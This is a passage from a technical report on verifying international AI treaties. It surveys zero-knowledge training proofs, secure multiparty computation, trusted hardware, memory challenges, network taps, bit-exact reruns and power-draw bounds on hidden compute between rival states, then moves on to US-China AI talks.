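This matters less for State A's training claim, since hiding a large amount of computation takes many steps. The trainer can commit in advance to a maximum number of operations, and each proof adds one step's operations to a running total. If a step takes 10²⁰ operations, A's limit of 10²⁶ allows just under a million steps. The count begins with the starting weights, so the agreement should also require A to generate these from a public random seed. Otherwise A could begin with a model it had already trained.

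### What the 2 to 10% estimate covers

The 500,000-fold estimate is for proving the entire computation, while the 2 to 10% estimate covers what the trainer must do to make later checks possible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the checks themselves take a fraction of a percent of the training budget. Most of the difference comes from checking samples instead of the whole computation, which gives B a weaker guarantee.

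The largest part of the lower estimate, 1.6% to 8.2%, comes from making the training exactly repeatable, so that a rerun gives the same digits. The researchers got that range from tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s and applied it to a model with 405 billion. They expect hashing to add 0.5% to 1.5%, but this assumes better software than they have. Their current program instead adds 1.6% to 3.3%, plus 0.2% for reading the data, which would bring the total to about 3% to 12%.

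Large training runs often split each layer across several chips, and existing ways of making this computation repeatable lose 64% to 89% of the communication speed between chips. The low estimate depends on new software that avoids this loss. The researchers say they have not yet measured their targets for full training runs of models with 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

Storing the weights from each step is practical only for recent steps. One copy takes up 810 gigabytes, so the last 100 steps need 81 terabytes, but a million steps would need 810 petabytes. To prove an older step, the trainer would have to restart from a saved copy and repeat the training up to that point.

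The design covers only dense pre-training, the main training run of a model that uses all of its weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts like Llama 4 Maverick, reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or messages between chips inside the same machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add these cases without redesigning the system. State A's model may well use both mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning, which they acknowledge are increasingly important for the strongest models.

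They list 13 open problems and consider three critical. One is to make the backward pass through attention repeatable while adding less than 5% to its running time. Repeatability currently adds 23% to 82%, depending on the length of the text. Another is to work out exactly which network messages correspond to which values in the model.

The riskiest problem is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has demonstrated. They presumably mean with real floating-point arithmetic, because they also describe VeriLoRA, an integer-based system that proved single steps of a limited kind of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds each. If the problem can't be solved, they would have to rethink the protocol.

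Another open problem is how to distinguish chip faults from cheating. Chips occasionally make arithmetic errors without reporting them, and an auditor who found one would see a training step that didn't follow the description. If a treaty treated every such mismatch as a violation, a compliant state would sometimes be accused of cheating.

zkLLMPoT, which appeared in October 2026, offers a narrower guarantee. It covers only which weights the trainer committed to and what score they reach, and both are facts about the finished model. The guarantee would be the same whether A had used 10²⁵ operations or 10²⁷, so it can't tell B whether A stayed below its limit.

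## Computing jointly on a secret model and a secret test

A zero-knowledge proof hides State A's weights but not State B's questions. In the chemistry test, B sent A 100 questions with their answers, which did no harm because ordinary chemistry questions aren't secret. But questions about biological weapons could reveal to A what B's experts know and which routes to a weapon worry them most. A could also train its next model on the questions, so B could use each one only once.

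*Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues), which presents a system for questioning a secret model privately, points out that zero-knowledge proofs assume that only the prover has a secret. An earlier paper on the market for models, *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018), considers a buyer with a secret test T and a seller with a secret model M. They want to learn the score, Eval(T, M), without revealing T or M to each other. This secrecy keeps the seller from fitting the model to the test and the buyer from picking questions that this particular model gets wrong.

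### An imaginary referee

If both states trusted the same referee, A could give it the model's weights and B could give it the test questions. The referee would run the test, announce the score and destroy everything else. Secure multiparty computation replaces the referee with an exchange of messages between the two states. The protocol is secure if a dishonest party can do no more harm than it could with the referee.

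Many protocols start by splitting each secret number into random shares. Suppose one of A's weights is 7, and all arithmetic is again modulo 101. A picks a random number, here 60, keeps it as its own share, and sends B 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. Whatever the weight is, B's share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so B learns nothing about the weight from it, even with unlimited computing power.

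To multiply the weight by a public input of 3, each side multiplies its own share:

- A computes 60 × 3 = 180, which counts as 79.
- B computes 48 × 3 = 144, which counts as 43.

The results add up to 122, which counts as 21, the correct product. Neither side had to send a message. Addition is just as easy, because each side can add its own shares.

The computation takes more work when the input is secret too. Suppose B splits the input 3 into 90, which it gives to A, and 14, which it keeps. The product is now (60 + 48) × (90 + 14), which includes 60 × 14 and 48 × 90. Each of these combines a number only A has with one only B has.

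A common solution uses a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. Both sides hold shares of all three, but neither knows their values. Say a is 20, b is 50 and c is 1,000, which counts as 91. The two sides use their shares to work out and reveal 7 − 20, which counts as 88, and 3 − 50, which counts as 54. These differences give nothing away because a and b are random. The product is then

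7 × 3 = c + 88b + 54a + 88 × 54.

Each side computes the first three terms on its own shares, and one side adds the last term. The two sides then hold shares of 91 + 57 + 70 + 5 = 223, which counts as 21. Every multiplication of two secrets needs new random numbers. A dealer both sides trust can supply these in advance, or the two sides can generate them with slower cryptography.

In 1982 Andrew Yao posed the problem of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their fortunes. He later gave a general method for two parties. In 1987 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *How to Play Any Mental Game* how to turn any game with hidden information into a protocol for any number of players. The protocol leaks nothing as long as most of the players are honest. This method applies to B's test if the states can write both the model and the marking rule as a computation.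 Gordon (2010) writes in *On Fairness in Secure Computation* that the results of the 1980s cover essentially every security property except fairness, the requirement that nobody gets the result unless everybody does.

### A correct answer about the wrong model

A could enter the weights of a harmless model instead of its real one. The protocol would then return a correct score for the harmless model, just as the referee would.

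A can rule this out by publishing a commitment to its weights beforehand. The joint computation then checks that the weights A enters match the commitment, and stops if they don't. B still needs evidence that A deploys the committed model, such as FlashProve-style proofs for a sample of the deployed model's answers.

Conan works similarly. The owner commits to a model and proves in zero knowledge that it reaches the promised accuracy on test data the customer chose. The two then jointly compute answers from the same committed weights. To stop the owner from changing its shares during the computation, the customer picks a secret multiplier, say 17, and a secret offset, say 30. For its share of 60, the owner receives the tag 30 + 17 × 60 = 1,050, which is 40 modulo 101, without learning the multiplier or the offset. To pass off 61 as its share, the owner would need the tag 40 + 17 = 57, so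 it would have to guess the multiplier. Real systems use primes so large that a guess has almost no chance of succeeding.

Conan needs up to 163 times less communication and 67 times less computation than general protocols that protect against cheating. It achieves this partly by assuming that the customer follows the rules, which State A can't assume about State B.

B can enter a misleading input too. The 2018 paper notes that nothing stops a buyer from designing an especially hard test. If A's claim concerns a distribution D and B secretly draws harder requests, a compliant A could fail. B could commit to its test as well, so that a neutral panel could examine it if A disputed the result.

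### What the result gives away

The protocol hides everything except the result, which may itself be sensitive. If B receives the model's full answers, it can use them to distill the model. If the questions are about weapons, B also receives any forbidden help the model gives. Chen and colleagues exclude from their scope attacks that reconstruct a model from its answers, as other work on secure inference does.

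The states could agree that the protocol will reveal only whether A passed. Each test then gives B at most one bit of information, which is negligible compared with the size of the model. The states would also have to agree on the marking rule, because B could otherwise write one that made the verdict depend on an unrelated secret of A's. A limit on the number of tests would keep B from collecting many bits.

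Because the protocol reveals so little, a judge network would have to mark the answers inside the joint computation, where experts could not see them or correct its false alarms. The protocol could release only the flagged answers for experts to recheck, but those are the answers most likely to contain forbidden help.

Some facts about the model and the test usually remain visible. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) review 62 systems for running language models and similar networks privately, and note that hiding the weights usually doesn't hide the architecture, layer dimensions or text length.

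### Learning the result and then stopping

When two parties exchange messages in turn, one of them may learn the result first and stop before the other learns it. Cleve proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) that no protocol can fully prevent this kind of advantage, even for a task as simple as a joint coin toss.

At every point in the protocol, each party has a fallback result, the one it would announce if the other went silent. The two fallback results are independent at the start, but they have to agree at the end, so some of the messages in between must bring them closer together. Before sending such a message, a dishonest party can look at its own fallback result and decide whether to stop. If the protocol has r rounds and honest parties always agree, some such strategy shifts the odds of the other party's result by at least

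1/(8r + 2).

With 100 rounds, that is about 0.12 percentage points. A similar bound holds for larger groups if half the members may be dishonest, because the proof can treat the group as two camps. A general protocol that always gave both sides the result would let them toss a fair coin, so no such protocol exists.

Stopping early biases the coin toss only slightly, but it could matter much more in State B's test. If A saw that its model had failed, it could stop and blame the network. The simplest remedy is to deliver the result only to B and a neutral observer, so that A has to decide whether to stop without knowing the result. The agreement should also count an unexplained stop as a failure. Both sides could send their messages through the observer, who would record which side stopped responding.

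Genuine faults will happen, so the agreement should allow a limited number of restarts. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, notes that a party can block the result by refusing to send data, but that the data stay private. B could therefore restart with the same questions, which it couldn't safely do after a zero-knowledge test.

### Curious parties and cheating parties

A protocol may protect against two kinds of opponent. A curious party follows every instruction but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a cheating party may send anything. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume that the parties are curious but don't cheat, four protect against cheating, and three don't make their assumption clear.

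State B needs more than protection against curious parties, though that may be enough for a hospital and a software company with a contract between them. Chen and colleagues warn that in some protocols a cheating server can steal the customer's questions while returning answers that look correct.

Systems that protect against cheating have become faster, but mostly on small models. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-party system of this kind that runs GPT-2 and BERT, a language model from 2018. It is up to 5.3 times as fast as earlier protocols of its kind and, once its preparations are complete, about as fast as leading systems that protect only against curious parties. In August 2026, Lv, Zhang and colleagues reported in *SMASH* a system up to 18.9 times as fast as the leading alternatives. They say that earlier protocols with this protection had a "performance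 collapse" on large models.

Three-party protocols like Mosformer also need a third participant that won't secretly cooperate with either of the others. A neutral state could fill that role, but A and B would each have to trust it not to help the other.

### Minutes for every token

A language model run in the ordinary way spends most of its computing time on matrix multiplication. In joint computation, steps such as softmax tend to take the most time instead, because the parties have to exchange messages several times to complete each one.

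According to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026), a three-party system called PUMA became the first to run a model with 7 billion parameters in 2023, but most tests still use models no larger than BERT. *Puma* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the PUMA work, reports just under five minutes per token. A system called SIGMA reached 13 billion parameters in 2024. Das and colleagues found no larger dense model since then, except in a system that encrypts only part of the computation.

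They also projected the costs for larger models. The table shows their figures for SIGMA, PUMA, BumbleBee and NEXUS. BumbleBee needs only two parties, and NEXUS uses homomorphic encryption to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. All four assume curious parties.

| System | Participants | Per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Per token, projected for 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
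| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB of messages, 255–419 GB of keys | 115 s, 58 GB of messages, 1.4 TB of keys |
| PUMA | Three parties | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB |
| NEXUS, one request | Customer and server | 28 min | 4 h |
| NEXUS, 32 requests together | Customer and server | 52 s | 7.6 min |

PUMA's time here is for each token after the first, so it is lower than five minutes. SIGMA's times exclude preparing its keys, the random data that the dealer hands out in advance. The systems can't be ranked from this table because they ran on different hardware and their measurements include different parts of the work. Das and colleagues found only one pair with directly comparable published results among the 1,891 possible pairs of the 62 systems.

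A model with 70 billion parameters normally produces a token in tens of milliseconds. Joint computation therefore takes roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as long, while the best zero-knowledge proofs take less than 100 times as long.

At these speeds, B could still run a short test. A multiple-choice question needs only a one-token answer, so SIGMA would take about 3.2 hours to run 100 questions on a model with 70 billion parameters, plus roughly 33 hours to move the keys over a fast local network. But a behaviour test with 30,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take one installation about 11 years and use more than four million terabytes of keys.

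Gradual improvements won't close this gap soon. *FuseFSS* (2026), which builds on the same technique as SIGMA, cut running time for a large version of BERT by 26% and key size by 24%.

Much faster private systems exist, but they give up something that A or B needs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) proposed hiding a few tokens with known results among a user's encrypted ones. A provider that can't tell which tokens are which has to run the right model to get the known results right. With SIGMA, this was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge system it was compared with, but someone has to compute the known results from public weights. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) lets a laptop or desktop check a remote server's work on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 at 7 to 33 tokens per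 second. It also needs public weights, and at this speed the server sees the questions.

### A chip in place of the referee

Trusted hardware gives the referee's job to a computer with a specially designed chip. The test then runs as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
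2. As the computer starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it.
3. Each state sends the computer a new random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the software hashes and a fresh encryption key. This signed report is an attestation.
4. Each state checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it has inspected and compiled itself. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one.
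5. If everything matches, A encrypts its weights with the computer's key and B does the same with its questions. The computer runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

This is far cheaper because the chip works on ordinary numbers at almost full speed. It encrypts only data that leave the protected area, for example on their way to memory. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7%. At the commercial prices that API-TAIL reported for mid-sized models, 30,000 requests would cost less than $24, and the protection would add less than $2.

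As Allen and colleagues describe it, such a computer certifies that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input. This doesn't guarantee that A supplied the right weights, so the program should also check them against A's commitment, which would take minutes at most.

*TRUCE* (2024) proposed this kind of arrangement for keeping benchmark questions secret. The trial that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute ran that year used GPT-2 and five rows of test data. In November 2026, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues) reported a trial with a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The outside evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used secret prompts from a benchmark by MLCommons, which develops tests for AI systems. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks and other dangers,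 and no model had processed them before. The test ran on an H100 in Google's cloud, and AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own prompts.

Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do. Code review is difficult because the software that runs a model may be secret too. Their solution lets the owner redact parts of its code, while the computer checks that the redacted parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. They couldn't fully apply this to Gemini because replacing Google's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering work.

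Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the operating system's builds exactly. The trial relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, so Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud, also helped to vouch for the result. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted this arrangement, but State B could hardly accept it from State A.

### Whom each state has to trust

Both states have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that this means trusting one of a few companies, namely AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Anyone who obtained a chip's secret key, or could certify a false one, could produce valid attestations for software that never ran. All three companies are based in the United States, so a rival state would have to consider whether the US government could compel them to help forge attestations.

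The states also have to trust whoever has physical access to the computer. Gloria Z notes that designers originally meant this hardware to withstand hostile software, and that a state with the chips in its own buildings is much harder to defend against. Researchers published more failures of trusted hardware in 2025 and 2026, and some of the known attacks break the privacy of the kind of AI service described here.

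If A hosts the computer, it may be able to read B's questions or forge the result. If B hosts it, A risks having its weights stolen. A neutral site with guards from both states would reduce both risks, but they would still have to trust the chip manufacturer. Running the test on chips from two manufacturers would make the result harder to forge but the weights easier to steal, as using two commitment designs would.

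The states could also limit the damage from a compromised chip by having the protected computer produce a zero-knowledge proof of the score. B would check the proof against its own questions and A's commitment. A could read the questions if it had secretly broken into the chip, but it couldn't fake the score, because the proof is sound whatever the prover does. The test would take up to about 100 times as much computing as an ordinary one, which is far less than joint computation requires.

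## Why no protocol can show that there is no other model

Proofs and trusted hardware can tell State B a good deal about the model that State A presents for testing. The absence claim, that A has no other such model, concerns everything A doesn't present. No exchange of messages can establish it if two premises hold:

- Everything B learns comes in messages from machines that A has declared.
- A can run another model on an undeclared machine without changing any of those messages.

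B then receives the same messages, with the same probabilities, whether or not the second model exists. Any test of the messages that accepts an honest A 95% of the time will also accept a dishonest A 95% of the time. This reasoning informally extends the single-channel argument and is not a published theorem.

Extra questions, random challenges and unlimited computing power don't help B, because the undeclared machine never has to respond to anything. Cryptography doesn't help either, because every message here can be true. In the single-channel argument, A had to lie about its model, and a proof about committed weights could expose the lie.

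The first premise fails if B has other sources of information, such as satellite images, informers or inspectors. The second fails if A has nowhere to run another model. To establish this, B would have to know about every suitable chip A owns and know that declared work keeps each one fully occupied. Hidden work would then displace declared work, and B would notice late or missing results.

### Filling a machine's memory

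A second model would take up memory while running, so B could try to leave no room for it. In 2015, Stefan Dziembowski and co-authors published a general method called a proof of space. The verifier sends a short seed, which the prover expands into a huge file and stores. The prover commits to the file with a Merkle root, and the verifier asks for entries at random positions. Missing entries are slow to recompute, so a prover that hasn't set aside the space can't answer in time.

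A research note from December 2025, *notes on software based compute usage verification*, applies a similar idea to AI chips. In its simplest protocol, B fills 99% of a chip's memory with random bits and asks for them back at the end of the period. Random bits can't be compressed, so the chip has to keep them all. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes, that leaves 0.8 gigabytes, which is too little even for a model with 7 billion parameters, since it needs 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. But the test shows little if the machine can store the bits on a disk instead.

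A second protocol therefore uses deadlines:

1. B sends a seed of 100 bits. The chip expands it with a deliberately slow function until the result fills nearly all of its memory.
2. B keeps sending new seeds. Each one picks out about half of the stored bits, and the chip reports whether their sum is odd or even.
3. B reports a violation if an answer is wrong or takes more than twice as long as an honest chip would need.

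A chip that has discarded a sizeable part of the data can only guess, and it has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row. Rebuilding the data takes at least ten times as long as an honest answer.

Prompt, correct answers show that some memory close enough to reply in time was almost full, but not which machine it was in. Reading local memory takes 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds, and fetching data from another server over a fast network takes one or two, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably tell these delays apart.

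The research note calls its own protocol "very brittle", and its author has not tried it on an H100. A more basic drawback is that a chip with full memory can't do anything useful, so the protocol verifies only that a machine is idle. Extending it to a machine that runs an approved model would require a form of cryptography that is far too slow. B could still occasionally use memory challenges to erase whatever a machine holds. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the memory of a whole group of servers and hours for their built-in drives.

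Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, also test whether a chip's arithmetic units are free by timing the chip as it multiplies large random matrices and solves other puzzles. They offer the response times as heuristic indicators of how busy the chip is, not as proofs.

### Recording what enters and leaves

B can learn more about a working data centre from its cables. Cankaya describes a system for two hostile states, neither of which trusts the other's chips:

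1. B installs network taps on the cables that connect a group of A's servers to the outside. A glass splitter copies the light in each cable, and the tap hashes the data.
2. Only the hashes go to B. A gets a copy of them and recomputes them from its own record of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
3. A stores the traffic and lists what each part of it was, for example the answer to a particular request.
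4. Later, B picks hashes at random, and A has to bring the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data centre.
5. At least three isolated computers there rerun the declared computation. A trusts one of them, B trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They release a verdict only if they all agree.

The only parts that both states have to trust are simple optical ones, such as the splitters, which have no electronics and are open to inspection by both. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap design of this kind for every outside link of a data centre with 100,000 or more AI chips.

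A writes the Merkle-tree log itself, so the log may not match what A's users received. The taps fix this weakness because B's own device hashes the data as they cross the cable, and A can't revise those hashes afterwards. The rerun then tests whether the declared computation produces the recorded result, a property that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls faithfulness. B also needs uniqueness, which means that A couldn't feasibly have produced a convincing declaration without running the computation.

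Training is harder to monitor this way because the chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. The taps must either surround the whole training cluster or record its internal links, as the zero-knowledge training protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also requires.

Data can also leave by radio or through power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such leaks below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a 200-gigabyte model would take about 50 years to leak out. But a token of text takes only about 17 bits, so a hidden model's answers could leave at around 60 tokens per second at the same rate.

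The system is still a design, and Cankaya published the draft partly to attract corrections. It is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

### What rounding leaves unexplained

Reruns work best if they reproduce A's results exactly. But rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms, and that order varies with the chip, the software and sometimes the batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together). So B has to accept near matches if it reruns an honest answer under different conditions.

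Accepting near matches gives A some freedom to deviate. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) points out that small deviations could carry hidden messages or conceal extra work, such as an unreported request in each batch. If a chip handles 64 requests at a time and A reports 63, the unreported one accounts for about 1.6% of the work, and its effect on the other answers looks like ordinary rounding. Statistical schemes, including DiFR and one by Rinberg and co-authors, can put an upper limit on how much information such deviations carry, but they can't reduce it to zero.

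Exact agreement would remove this freedom, and it has become much cheaper. One approach uses software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. An early version reduced throughput by about 20%, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models. Cankaya leaves the software as it is and has the owner record five things:

- the type of chip,
- the exact weights,
- how the owner split the model across chips,
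- the software versions, and
- the batch size at each step.

With these fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, except in a few models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, so the extra record is one whole number per step.

The verifier, B, doesn't need the same chips as A. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test on a 4,000-token text, all 71 million intermediate values it predicted were correct. Suppose B checks 3,200 sequences a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters. This gives B a 96% chance of catching A if A misreports 0.1% of its records. The arithmetic alone would need about three server processors, and imitating the rounding would raise that to at least 30. So far the program covers only a small model with 4 billion parameters,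 and it doesn't cover training.

Software whose rounding does not depend on the batch size puts B at a disadvantage, because an unreported request leaves no trace in the other answers. An agreement could instead require software whose rounding does depend on the batch size. A rerun with the wrong size would then usually give different answers, though Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results.

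### Spare capacity on a known machine

Even an exact rerun confirms only the work that A declared. B also has to add up that work and compare it with what the machine could have done. This is difficult with language models because, as *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) notes, memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate answers, so much of its arithmetic capacity may sit idle even when the chip is busy.

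A power meter can narrow the gap, since every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden computation a perfect meter can't exclude, as a share of the machine's capacity for declared work. If declared work takes up a share h of that capacity, the bound is

β(h) = min[ s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ ].

The first expression is based on energy use. On Nvidia's A100 chips, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. A run that appears to be declared work with a high energy use per operation could therefore be declared work with a lower energy use, plus hidden work. The constant s reflects this uncertainty, and b reflects uncertainty about the power an idle machine draws. The second expression is the capacity left over, where γ is the speed of the hidden work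 relative to the declared work. For example, γ is 2 if the hidden work uses 8-bit integers and the declared work uses 16-bit numbers.

The bound on hidden work is highest when declared work takes up 42% of capacity. The other 58%, run at double speed, leaves room for hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. This is a cautious upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hides at least 0.41 times that capacity. Under the strictest conditions they considered, such as letting the verifier rerun the declared work at a known operating point, the bound falls to 0.059. At full declared use the bound is zero, because the machine has no time left for hidden work.

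If the same fractions held for a cluster that could perform 10²⁷ operations over the life of a treaty, the worst case would leave room for more than eleven times A's training limit of 10²⁶. The strictest conditions would leave room for 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the limit.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests whether the pattern of a chip's supply current reveals what kind of work it is doing. On two recordings that the researchers had not used to set up the check, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the periods when the chip was doing its declared work of writing answers. The scores for declared work also overlapped slightly with those for periods when another job shared the chip, so a stricter threshold would catch more hidden work but also raise more false alarms.

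### Chips that nobody has counted

These checks cover only machines that B knows about. An undeclared machine has no tap or meter and receives no memory challenges, so the second premise still holds for it. The claim that A has no other model then depends on how many chips A has and where they are. How much hardware A would need depends on what it wants to hide.

| What A might hide | What it needs |
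|---|---|
| A training run of 10²⁶ operations | About 29,000 H100s for 100 days, drawing 20 megawatts for the chips alone |
| A running copy of a model with 100 billion weights | Four H100s |
| A stored copy of that model | A 200-gigabyte file |

The first row assumes that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. A site of that size needs a large power supply, cooling and many chips from a few manufacturers, so B has a reasonable chance of finding it. Four chips fit in one server. The stored file needs no AI chip, and A could keep it on a drive in a safe.

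B may therefore be able to support a claim that A isn't training another large model, but can hardly support a claim that A doesn't have one. If A trained a second model before the agreement began, counting chips would not reveal it.

Even for training, the count has to be very accurate. Suppose A owns a million H100s and B can account for 99% of them. The remaining 10,000 could complete the same training run in about 290 days.

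### A comparison with nuclear warheads

Arms control has a close parallel. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a zero-knowledge protocol that lets an inspector confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead without learning its design, which the host country must keep secret. The inspector compares the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

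A beam of neutrons passes through the object to a set of detectors on the other side. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with counts beforehand. If the template would add about 300 counts at one detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the host loads about 700. After the exposure, every detector shows about 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape. If a fake lets through 400 neutrons at that point, the detector shows 1,100. Random variation is only about 32 counts, so a difference of this size at several detectors would expose the fake.

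The host could try to load the detectors so that a fake passes. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the object. A set loaded for the fake gives the wrong total behind the template. The host therefore has at most a 1 in 2 chance of cheating undetected in one test, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in all ten if they repeat the test ten times.

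Earlier systems measured a warhead's radiation directly and relied on a computer to show inspectors only a yes or no. Cankaya cites this history as a reason to avoid designs that need a chip both states trust, because after three decades of work, arms control researchers had built such electronics only for extremely simple tasks.

The warhead protocol shows only that the object matches the template, so two identical fakes would pass. Inspectors could take the template from a randomly chosen deployed missile, on the assumption that a state wouldn't rely on missiles with fake warheads, but this evidence comes from outside the protocol. A match also doesn't reveal how many other warheads the host has. A proof about committed weights has the same two limits. It can show that an answer came from the model B tested, but not that A relies on this model for its most important work, or that A has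 no other model.

### Detection that is likely and early enough

Nuclear negotiators have also had to decide how much of this uncertainty to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the talks on a complete test ban in early 1963. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

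Daley doesn't expect AI treaties to overcome the problem: "We will not prove the negative." He thinks a treaty should aim to detect serious cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

This is a much weaker requirement than proof. Cankaya cites a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If A would lose four times as much by getting caught as it would gain by cheating, a detection probability above 25% is enough. The rule is less reassuring when the gain is very large. Daley warns that a big enough lead in AI might give a state a lasting, decisive advantage, and a state seeking that advantage might accept a high risk of exposure.

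Clean inspections can also make B more confident that A has no hidden training site, without proving it. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 20% chance that A has one, and B's inspections would find it 90% of the time. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 2.4%.

The time it takes to find a site matters as much as the chance of finding it. If B has a 10% chance each month of finding a hidden site, it has a 72% chance of finding it within a year, but only a 27% chance within three months, about the length of the 100-day run. To have a 90% chance within three months, B would need a monthly chance of about 54%. Daley points out that finding the site after A has trained and copied the model no longer serves as a warning.

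More intrusive inspections would raise these odds but also reveal more of A's secrets. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side stressed the assumptions that suited it.

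Daley suggests that the parties test monitoring methods together, against threats agreed in advance, before their positions harden. Scientists from several countries spent two decades on such work for the later nuclear test-ban treaty. For AI, the parties would need much shorter rounds of testing and would have to decide how large a hidden training run inspections must be able to find, with what probability and how soon.

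## What AI agreements need to verify, rule by rule

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They had not agreed to limit how either country trains or releases models.

The talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the visit produced no major breakthroughs.

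In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Public statements also don't specify who will staff the incident channel or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

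The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account quotes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but mentions no agreement on military use (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

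A rule about human involvement in military decisions would be among the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort. Software determines whether a drone waits for a person's approval before attacking, and its operator can change that software after an inspection. By contrast, an agreement to exchange testing methods needs hardly any verification, because each side can try the other's methods on its own models.

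*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An agreement to pace automated AI development would need rules like the ones State A and State B are considering.

### What four reports consider feasible

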